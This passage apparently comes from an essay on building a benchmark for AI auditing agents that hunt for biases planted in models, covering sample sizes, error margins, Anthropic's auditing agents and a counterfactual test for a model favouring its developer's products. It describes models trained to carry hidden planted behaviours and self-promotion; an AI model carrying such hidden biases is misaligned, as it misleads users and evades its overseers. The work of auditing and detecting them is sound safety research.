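An agent that can only hold conversations might find the 10-point bias if it thought of the right attribute. To have a fair chance of finding the others, it would need a tool that runs thousands of pairs and returns the statistics. Auditors with access to probabilities or activations might need far fewer pairs, and the benchmark would measure the difference.

The agent should have to name one attribute and the direction of the bias, or answer that there is no bias. The *AuditBench* agent submits ten guesses, but ten guesses from a list of 100 attributes would include the right one 10% of the time by luck. Thirty strongly biased models, each shrunk to three sizes, would give 90 test models. With 30 models at each size, a detection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 points. If 30 clean models produced no false alarms, the false-alarm rate would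 probably be below 10%.

This benchmark would still test only biases that someone had thought to list. Planting biases with a faulty reward model instead of chosen examples would make their origin more realistic, though harder to control.

### Audits before release

Developers already test their auditing agents on models with planted behaviours. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent, developed for the assessment of Claude 4, that holds hundreds of conversations in parallel. The agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the agents had trouble with subtle behaviours such as self-promotion.

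A commercial model might favour its developer's products, which would be a form of self-promotion. Developers could measure this bias without an agent by showing the model descriptions of two products, one labelled with the developer's name and the other with a competitor's, and asking which to buy. Swapping only the names would give a counterfactual pair. Invented products would work best, because the model may know of real differences between existing ones.

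OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A developer can be more specific about a small preference by publishing the measured effect with its confidence interval.
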